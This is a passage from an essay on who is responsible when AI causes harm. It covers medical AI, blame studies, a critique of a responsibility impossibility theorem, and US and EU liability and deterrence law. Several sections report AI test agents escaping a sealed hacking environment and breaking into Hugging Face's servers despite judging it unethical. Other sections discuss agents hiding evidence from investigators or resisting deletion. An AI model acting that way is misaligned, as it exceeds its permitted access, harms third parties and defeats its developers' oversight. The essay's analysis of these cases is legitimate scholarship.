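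Overruling the system may itself be careless. Suppose that when it departs from the guidelines, its treatments seriously harm 4 patients in 100, while standard care would have harmed 10. A doctor who overruled it whenever she could not follow its reasoning would seriously harm 6 more patients in 100. If Marsh had insisted on the standard drugs and Ruth had died, Ruth's family could fairly have asked why Marsh ignored a system with a better record than her own.

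Doctors can still have good reasons to overrule the system. If Ruth had mentioned an allergy not in her file, Marsh would have had information the system lacked. But such cases may become rare, and then the doctor's approval is close to a formality. Sparrow raised the same worry about fighter pilots who rely on a computer's picture of the battle to decide whether to fire. A hospital that keeps a doctor in this position has somebody to name in its report, but she has little control over the decision.

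Greater ability can also strengthen the case for holding people responsible, because it can make results easier to predict even as it makes methods harder to follow. A beginner playing against a chess computer cannot predict its next move but can be quite sure of losing. The users of a superhuman medical system might likewise know its success rate precisely without understanding any of its choices. They would not control the treatment, but they would know the risk, so it would be fair to expect them to decide carefully whether to use the system.

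A superhuman system might also foresee harms that no doctor could, and warn of them. If it did so reliably, Marsh would be better informed than with a human colleague. If it foresaw Ruth's deafness and gave no warning, it would be the only party that met the knowledge condition, and the case for treating it as a wrongdoer in its own right would be at its strongest.

### Whom people actually blame

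Psychologists have found that ordinary people do blame machines. In a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, which Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. In an earlier study by Hinds and colleagues, people gave robots less responsibility when the robots looked less human. Danaher objects that a robot's looks should not affect whether it is to blame, and worries that companies could design robots to take the blame for them.

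In 2021 Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha published *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, which reported two experiments about bail decisions, with 200 participants each. Participants rated human and AI decision-makers on eight kinds of responsibility. They blamed the AI about as much as a human for the same decision, but gave humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to make sure things go well. They expected both to justify their decisions.

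Another experiment from that year resembles Ruth's case. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Marsh therefore could not have counted on the public's sympathy if she had overruled the system and Ruth had come to harm.

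A newer study suggests that jurors may be more likely to side against a doctor who missed something an AI system detected. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient if the radiologist had used no AI, 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and about 73% if the system had detected it.

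These participants read short stories about strangers, and real victims may react differently. None of the systems was superhuman. Still, the results suggest that people blame someone even when a machine is involved, and that the human who disagreed with the machine is a likely target. This supports Danaher's fear of scapegoating, but it can't show that the people blamed are morally responsible.

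### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga think the gap is more than a philosophical worry. They offer a proof that, once AI agents become autonomous enough, nobody can assign responsibility properly within certain groups of people and AI agents. They require a proper assignment to meet four conditions:

1. Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share of responsibility.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
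3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score multiplies two measures, which are how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

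Let *a* be the lowest such score in the loop. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, there is then some outcome that nobody outside the loop affects and that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares of the loop's *n* members can therefore total at most *n*(1 − *a*). Since the shares must add up to 1, the conditions conflict whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is two-thirds for a loop of three. If the lowest score in that loop is 0.7, the shares total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

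The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is, at least approximately, a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent chooses on its own. It assumes that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that people can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they can affect it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that more oversight or better records would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

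Even on these assumptions, the theorem applies to few of the cases that Tibebu and Shemtaga describe. Their hospital scores 0.175, far below the limit of 0.667. A group of financial traders and trading agents scores 0.621 and crosses the limit only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase its autonomy. A government office in which officials review AI drafts and send nothing back has no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups but, as they say, this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

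Ruth's treatment also falls outside the theorem, because Marsh approved the plan once and the system received no feedback. If the hospital had fed Ruth's daily test results and Marsh's comments into the system, there would have been a loop, but its autonomy score would have been very low because Marsh approved every dose. Her approval counts as control in the score, even though she did not understand what she was approving. So no problem follows from the theorem in the kind of case where superhuman ability would cause one.

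The conditions themselves are also questionable. Matthias's example of a vehicle on Mars suggests that responsibility can add up to less than 1, since sometimes nobody is responsible. Kiener's example of two assassins suggests that it can add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend their fourth condition partly by citing a legal rule that can make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, but if two defendants are each liable for the whole harm, their shares total 2.

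The limit on foresight is even harder to accept. Suppose a drunk driver has one chance in a thousand of killing somebody on the way home, and he does kill somebody. The second condition would limit his share of responsibility to a thousandth. Nobody else could make up the rest, so the four conditions would conflict over an ordinary road death with no AI involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this conflict only by assuming that, below their limit, the probabilities with which the contributors could foresee the outcome add up to at least 1.

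The proof also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that because people know little about what an autonomous agent will do, nobody can assign a high probability to the outcome. But someone who knows nothing about how a fair coin will land can still give heads a probability of one half, and Marsh may have no idea which drugs the system will choose and still be 90% sure that the patient will recover. An inequality in their appendix includes the outcome's background probability, but their main result leaves it out, so the limit of 1 − 1/*n* does not follow in general.

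These objections still leave room for a more modest claim. When people and AI agents keep reacting to each other, the effects of one member's actions may not separate cleanly from everyone else's, and it can be a mistake to look for each individual's share. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility claim no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole. People already talk this way when they say a hospital let a patient down.

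## Whether civil and criminal law can still find someone at fault

A court can find someone legally at fault even when nobody clearly deserves moral blame, because the law has its own tests of fault, and some are easier to meet than the standard for moral blame. Lawyers could apply those tests to AI agents only in hypothetical cases until July 2026, when OpenAI provided a real one.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it believed it had sealed off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that they were after information they needed for a task. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges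 that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had broken into at least three organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google then disclosed an incident too.

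These agents were far from superintelligent, but the case is still a fair early test of whether the law can handle an AI agent doing something its makers neither ordered nor watched. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen the target or noticed the attack while it was happening.

### Nobody meant to hack anyone

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an easy case. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that there was no sign of any company directing its agents to enter another network. Raj thought that even if an agent acted intentionally, prosecutors would find it hard to attribute that intention to the company.

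Two former prosecutors were less sure. Sid Mody said the case law could develop in several directions. Michael Zweiback said the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, meaning that it knowingly took an unjustified risk. Recklessness is much easier to prove than intent to hack someone, but it may not be enough under the 1986 Act. One of the Act's offences covers people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally.

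The agents came closer to the required state of mind than any human did. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites a METR report to argue that some agents knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If a human employee had written that and then broken into the servers, prosecutors could have used it against the employee and probably against OpenAI too. American federal courts hold a company criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But an AI agent is not an employee or any other kind of person in law, so its conduct alone can't make the company liable under this rule.

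Prosecutors can sometimes convict a defendant of a crime that requires knowledge even if the defendant did not actually know. Under the American doctrine of willful blindness, people count as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided finding out. A courier who believes his suitcase very probably contains drugs can still be convicted of knowingly carrying them if he deliberately avoids opening it.

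LASST uses this idea in its civil suit. California's own computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes to be accessed". Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or in willful blindness. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed its tests on July 7, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but this falls far short of knowing that they were breaking into another company. Willful blindness would require that OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out, not just that it failed to look carefully enough.

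The gap in criminal law therefore exists only in statutes that require intent. Legislators have long created offences that do not. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. It was enough that he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. Congress could similarly make it an offence, without requiring intent, to run an AI agent that breaks into somebody's computer.

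Few people object to small fines without proof of a guilty mind, such as Park's $250 fine, but many who want AI companies held to account would consider a ten-year prison sentence on the same basis unjust. A new offence also cannot do much if nobody prosecutes it. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would seem to exclude all four companies.

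### Harm of a foreseeable kind

A negligence claim needs no proof of intent, but the general kind of harm must have been foreseeable. Courts hardly ever ask whether anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events, so an AI system's unpredictability does not necessarily protect its maker from liability.

The standard illustration is a case the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole and caused a violent explosion, and the younger boy, aged eight, was badly burnt. Although no one could have expected the explosion, the judges held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burnt.

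A year later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A worker had let a lid slip into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and injured a man standing nearby. The judges accepted that a splash was foreseeable, but they treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, so the man lost. Such results depend a great deal on how broadly a judge describes the harm. The judges in the earlier case had treated an explosion as just another way of getting burnt, and it is not obvious why an eruption should not count as just another way of getting splashed.

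Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together for two and a half days to break into that particular company. Described more broadly, AI agents with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards got out of a test and hacked somebody. OpenAI plainly foresaw something of that sort, or it would have had no reason to seal the test environment.

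California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the broader description when he sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections when testing models it knew were unpredictable, missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

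Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort, and of breaching California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safeguards. He isn't suing for negligence, but a negligence claimant would make much the same argument. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to make the company stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would come to only about $200,000. A judge might instead count each person OpenAI misled, which would produce a much larger sum, but the order to change how it tests models probably matters more to the company than either figure.

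OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

A lab's complaint about being singled out may be politically fair, but it could count against the lab in a negligence case. If every major lab had identified the problem, a reasonable lab would have expected it. Showing that competitors take the same risks is not a complete defence either. In 1932 an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had missed the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time,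 but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

OpenAI has also called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". After the disclosures of 2026, no developer can credibly claim to be surprised when a model escapes from a hacking test, and developers will gradually lose this defence for any kind of harm that happens more than once.

Superhuman AI would put more strain on another part of negligence law, which usually requires the claimant to show what the defendant should have done differently. After the Hugging Face attack, it was easy to name precautions, such as a better-sealed environment and somebody watching the alarms. If a far more capable system defeated every known safeguard, the only precaution left might be not running it. Courts seldom call a whole activity negligent when people carry it out as carefully as they can.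 They are more likely to treat it as abnormally dangerous, as American courts do with blasting, and apply strict liability.

### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02.

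*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to rule out this argument, cites the case and notes that no defendant has ever won by making the argument. Legislators passed the bill anyway, and since January 2026 *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

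The section is narrower than it sounds. While the bill was before the legislature, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted another committee's view that defendants might argue that an autonomous system "acted unforeseeably" and that the bill sought to stop them. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others, so they can still make that argument.

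Section 1714.46 therefore bars a developer from arguing to a jury that the AI caused the harm, an excuse that was already failing. The developer may still argue that the AI did something no reasonable developer would have expected, and the section leaves that more serious question to ordinary negligence law. Jurors may see little difference between the two arguments, but the second is far stronger, and it will become stronger still if AI systems become capable of things their developers cannot imagine.

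The section also applies only to harm "to the plaintiff". That would cover Hugging Face if it sued, but it is less clear whether an organisation that nobody hacked is covered. LASST relies on the section, and a judge may have to decide the point.

Employers usually aren't vicariously liable for what employees do purely for their own purposes. The Assembly committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI agent might make a similar argument, that the agent had acted on its own. The argument would be weak in the Hugging Face case, because the agents were apparently trying to complete their task, though by forbidden means. A delivery driver who speeds to finish his round is still working for his employer. But judges would first have to extend vicarious liability from people to software, which they have not generally done.

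### When the victim does not sue

In private law, courts usually consider fault only if the victim sues. If a builder drops a brick on someone's car and the owner doesn't sue, no court will decide whether the builder was careless. Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by early October.

Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, has said that this is why his organisation went ahead. He called Hugging Face the obvious plaintiff and cited "structural reasons" for its inaction, but did not explain them in the reported remarks. Some possible reasons could apply to any victim. A technology company may depend on AI developers for business, or settle privately to avoid publicity. It may not know that an agent has been in its systems. The more heavily an economy relies on a few AI developers, the more victims will have a reason to keep quiet.

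Somebody else can sue, but on different terms. LASST brought its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have suffered a loss of their own. It says its staff took dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's highest court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter an unfair practice, which supports LASST's argument. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, directly or through its agents, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

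An order against *knowing* access would probably not have prevented the July attack, if OpenAI is right that it did not know. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that seriously threaten the public, and such an order could cover how OpenAI runs its tests.

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the same San Francisco court for a much broader order, which would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that these nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and on having diverted resources from other work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they name five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence,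 letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits' evidence includes the executives' own words. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant who had publicly estimated a 25% risk of disaster could hardly call the disaster unforeseeable. This case is different because the worst harms the nonprofits describe have not happened. Their suit asks one judge to weigh the possible benefits of a whole technology against its possible catastrophes, which is normally a legislature's job. A judge could reject that request and still order safer testing, for which the nonprofits can point to specific incidents.

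Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no reported ruling in the nonprofits' case, and Florida's request was still pending. By early December, no reported decision had settled whether OpenAI is liable for the attack on Hugging Face. So far, these cases show which arguments lawyers think are worth making but offer very little evidence of which will win.

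### Chatbots as defective products

Lawsuits over ordinary chatbots have progressed further. In *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve California cases against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT psychologically harmed them or their family members, and several are relatives of people who died by suicide. OpenAI supported the request for coordination. The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

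The plaintiffs rely on product liability as well as negligence, so their lawyers can focus on ChatGPT's design and need not explain why it produced a particular sentence. The plaintiffs object to its humanlike mannerisms, its tendency to agree with users, and its memory, which stores intimate details about those users. Engineers may be unable to explain why the model produced certain words, but people decided to give it a memory and make it sound sympathetic, so on this account the harm traces back to human choices.

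Two old concepts cause trouble, and one is the idea of a product. Strict product liability does not generally apply to services, and OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product for claims about its design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling let those claims go ahead but did not decide whether they were true.

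The other difficulty is proving that a design was defective. American courts often expect the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible. An engineer can testify that a wider foot would have kept a ladder upright, but a chatbot's answers don't come from any particular line of code that a better engineer would have written differently. Plaintiffs can still propose safeguards around the model, such as a system that ends a conversation or alerts a human when a user seems to be in danger. This approach works for a chatbot, whose makers can recognise a bad conversation, but it may work less well for a system whose harmful plans look harmless to every human reviewer.

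The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive to deal with some of this. Member states are due to apply the new version to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

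The directive also covers products that keep learning. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This almost directly addresses the case of Matthias's lift, whose makers could not predict what it would learn. However, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. Foreseeability therefore still matters, but it now depends on what all of science could have revealed.

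None of this would have helped Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim under the directive and OpenAI's test models were not on the market. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped businesses as well. Its main provision would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's breach of a duty of care and what its AI system did, if it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company in Hugging Face's position must rely on the fault rules of its own country.

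### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest a more general approach. They start from the same problem that hinders a hacking prosecution, which is that much of the law depends on what somebody intended or knew, and in their view AI programs do neither. Companies could exploit that. An American newspaper may lose a libel case if its reporter knowingly prints a lie about a senator. If an AI system invents the same lie and the paper publishes it automatically, possibly nobody knew it was false.

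Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards to AI instead of looking for a state of mind in the machine. Judges would compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or they could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Courts have treated people this way for centuries. A man who builds a haystack that catches fire and burns down his neighbour's cottage is negligent if a reasonable person would have built it differently, even if he did his best. The people and companies who design and use the AI system would be liable, so courts would not need to try the system itself.

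The principle behind this is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. It clearly applies to the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had hired human security testers and they had broken into another company to finish an assignment, OpenAI would be under great pressure to answer for them. It is hard to see why OpenAI should be better off because the testers were software.

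Ayres and Balkin's proposal would work even if they are wrong that AI agents lack intentions, because an objective standard doesn't depend on whether there is a mind behind the conduct. They may be wrong, since an agent that describes its own plan as unethical and then carries it out does seem to have intentions. A better objection is that the standard suits compensation more than punishment. Most people think a murderer is worse than a careless driver because of what was in the murderer's mind, and a criminal law that ignored the difference would lose much of its point.

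A reasonable human may also be too low a standard for an AI with superhuman ability. Suppose an AI radiologist finds nearly every tumour that the best specialists find, and many that they miss. If a court asks only whether a competent specialist would have seen a particular tumour, the developer will have no legal reason to fix mistakes that all humans would have made too. Ryan Abbott, another legal scholar, has argued that once machines are reliably safer than people, courts should hold people to the machines' standard. By the same logic, courts could compare an AI system with others of its kind. But the most capable system in the world may have no comparable systems, and the court would then have to rely on experts who understand the work less well than the system does.

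### When a company has too little to lose

All of these doctrines end with someone paying, and they are supposed to make companies careful in advance. Learned Hand, the judge in the case of the tugs, set out the calculation behind this in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm.

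Suppose an AI company could spend $2 million on better containment to remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is five times what the precaution would cost. A court that knew these figures would find the company negligent if it skipped the precaution.

Now suppose the company has $100 million in assets. If the accident happens, it pays $100 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $900 million. The company's expected cost is only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so it saves money by skipping the $2 million precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $200 million to lose.

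Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the defendant still can't pay. Making the AI agent the defendant would help only if the agent had a great deal of money of its own. Large developers can pay for a billion-dollar accident, but not for a sufficiently larger one. A company with $100 billion that faces a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, while the expected loss to everyone is $10 billion.

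Law professor Gabriel Weil's first proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Much of a model's safety depends on research decisions that a jury could not sensibly second-guess, and strict liability would remove the need for it to do so.

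Weil would use punitive damages in cases that came close to disaster, because no company could pay for the harm of an actual disaster. American courts normally award these damages, on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would award them even without either, so that companies pay for the catastrophes they risked.

In the example, suppose that the same poor containment also creates a 10% chance of a minor accident costing $1 million. The company would escape $900 million of the damages from the possible disaster, which at a 1% chance has an expected value of $9 million. To offset this, a court would add $90 million to the damages for the minor accident, since a 10% chance of paying $90 million also has an expected value of $9 million. The company's expected cost is now 10% of $91 million plus 1% of $100 million, or $10.1 million, so it will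 buy the $2 million precaution.

The arithmetic works only if a court can estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 0.1%, the right addition would be $9 million rather than $90 million, and AI experts' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. The award could also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, and here they are ninety times. Weil's supporters could respond that the Court has also let judges consider the harm that the defendant's conduct was likely to cause, but a 1% chance is hard to call likely. Legislation would be safer than waiting for judges to adopt this approach themselves.

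The method also depends on near misses happening before a disaster, and a company pays for one only if a victim notices and sues. The Hugging Face attack is the kind of incident Weil has in mind, since the damage was limited but the same weakness might have led to something much worse. Yet as far as anyone has reported, the victim has not claimed any compensation. A sufficiently capable AI system might also avoid minor accidents and cause only a major one.

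Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance. If the company had to insure itself for the full $1 billion before it could run the model, an insurer would charge at least $10 million, but much less if the company could show it had bought the better containment. The insurer would then have its own reason to inspect the laboratory. Similarly, drivers already have to carry insurance because many of them could not pay for the worst harm they might do.

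Business groups object that heavy liability would discourage useful AI. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet made this objection to section 1714.46, which is far milder than anything Weil proposes. The objection is serious because a company that develops a cheap cure for malaria earns only a fraction of what the cure is worth to the world. If it must pay for all the harm its AI does while collecting only part of the benefit, it may hold back systems that would have done more good than harm. Weil's defenders can reply that governments can subsidise valuable research directly, without making strangers bear the losses from its accidents.

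Insurers have a more practical objection. They set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Congress faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act, as later amended, requires operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as the market offers and to contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. In return, the Act caps their liability. AI developers might accept a similar bargain, but the original problem would remain for any harm above the cap. Without a cap, insurers might refuse to sell coverage at any price. Requiring developers to buy it would then amount to a ban, and legislators would have to decide whether they wanted one.

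## Whether law can restrain an actor more capable than its enforcers

Damages and compulsory insurance make an AI company careful only if it expects someone to notice the harm and prove who caused it. Fines and prison sentences depend on the same expectation. These threats would not deter an AI agent that could hide its actions or that did not mind punishment, so it would need some other reason to obey the law.

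### Why people obey

The English legal philosopher John Austin argued in 1832 that laws are commands from a sovereign who is able and willing to punish disobedience. For Austin, having a legal duty means facing some "evil" for disobeying. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, made a similar argument in 1897. Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man ignores his neighbours' morals but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.

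H. L. A. Hart thought this left out most of what goes on in a working legal system. People also take the internal point of view, using rules as standards for judging their own conduct and other people's. At a red light at three in the morning, with nobody around and no camera, the bad man drives on, but someone who accepts the rule waits and would think less of a driver who didn't.

Countries rely on both fear of punishment and willing obedience to the law. A city can get by with a few thousand police officers because most residents would not burgle a house even if they were sure of getting away with it. The police can then concentrate on the few who would. If a city's AI agents obeyed only out of fear, the police would have to deter every one of them.

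An agent that accepted the law as a standard would solve this problem, and proposals for law-following AI aim to build one. Kolt doubts that engineers could reliably tell such an agent from one that only behaves well in tests, so it matters whether threats would work as a backup.

### How large a threat would have to be

A court that wanted to punish an AI agent could bar it from certain activities, seize its assets, or have it retrained or deleted. Kolt sees three difficulties. Companies may not want to build in penalties that would disable a profitable agent. People may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if they could, the threat of punishment may not influence its behavior, because its motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a corporation.

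A standard piece of economics, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, shows how much depends on the last two. A rational offender holds back only if

*p* × *S* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *S* is the size of the sanction and *G* is the gain from the offence.

If a fraud would bring in $50,000 and investigators catch one such fraud in ten, the sanction has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. If the offender can hide evidence well enough to reduce the chance of detection to one in a thousand, the sanction has to exceed $50 million. Hardly anyone could pay that, so the threat would be empty, and a mistaken conviction would ruin an innocent party. Governments usually prefer to raise the chance of detection by hiring more investigators, but this helps little if the offender is better at hiding evidence than they are at finding it.

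The formula also assumes that the offender minds the sanction. Adding a factor *w* for how much the offender cares changes the condition to *p* × *w* × *S* > *G*. For most people, *w* is around 1. But an AI agent's only goal might be to get a hospital's waiting list below a target by Friday. If it does so by removing patients from the list, and a court orders the agent deleted the following month, it loses nothing it was trying to achieve. Its *w* is zero, so no sanction is large enough to deter it.

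An agent that minded deletion would be easier to threaten but would also have a reason to resist or hide, as Salib and Goldstein's argument about conflict between humans and AI suggests. A high *w* can therefore lead to a low *p*.

### Threatening the company instead

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that law can shape how a self-driving car behaves because its manufacturer cares about money, even though the car does not. Suppose five teenagers run into the road after a ball, and the car must either hit them or swerve and overturn, injuring its passenger. If the manufacturer is strictly liable for all injuries, paying one victim costs less than paying five, so a company that cares only about profit will program the car to swerve. If victims who were themselves careless cannot claim, the company would owe the teenagers nothing but would still have to pay the passenger, so it will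 program the car not to swerve.

The example is unpleasant, but Casey finds the conclusion encouraging. If the machine's behaviour depends on the company's legal bills, voters can change it by changing the law, and nobody has to teach the machine ethics. Casey limits the argument to AI built for specific applications and expressly excludes systems as capable as a person in every area.

Two years later Casey was less confident. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey consider how an engineer would build a law into a machine. The engineer could write "never drive through a red light" as an absolute rule, but then the car would stay put even if a lorry were about to hit it. The engineer could instead treat the fine as one cost among others, in which case the car would sometimes run the light and incur the fine. Lemley and Casey expect designers to take the second approach in most cases,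 and so to deliberately build machines that act like Holmes's bad man.

They then list reasons why the costs might be wrong. A surgical robot may be trying to maximise successful operations, so somebody has to decide how many successes a $1 million lawsuit is worth. The company has to guess what juries will award for accidents that have never happened, and which of the firms that designed, trained and operated the robot will have to pay. Lost sales may matter more than the law, since people might refuse to buy a car that would sacrifice its driver. The programmers may also take little notice of the legal department.

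The link between a company's liability and its AI's behavior is even weaker with today's agents, because engineers cannot set how much weight a language model gives to breaking a rule, such as running a red light. The threat of liability can still make the company careful about what it releases, just as strict liability makes people reconsider keeping a tiger.

Threatening the developer with penalties addresses the problem of an agent that does not care about punishment, but it helps much less when the agent is good at hiding what it does. If investigators trace only one in a thousand of an agent's frauds, its developer also escapes liability for the other 999. Regulators can partly solve this by punishing conduct they can see, such as releasing an agent without the required tests, rather than waiting for harm they may never discover.

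### What AI agents do when breaking the rules pays

This question was purely theoretical until 2025, when researchers began putting AI agents in situations where breaking a rule is the easiest way to do the job.

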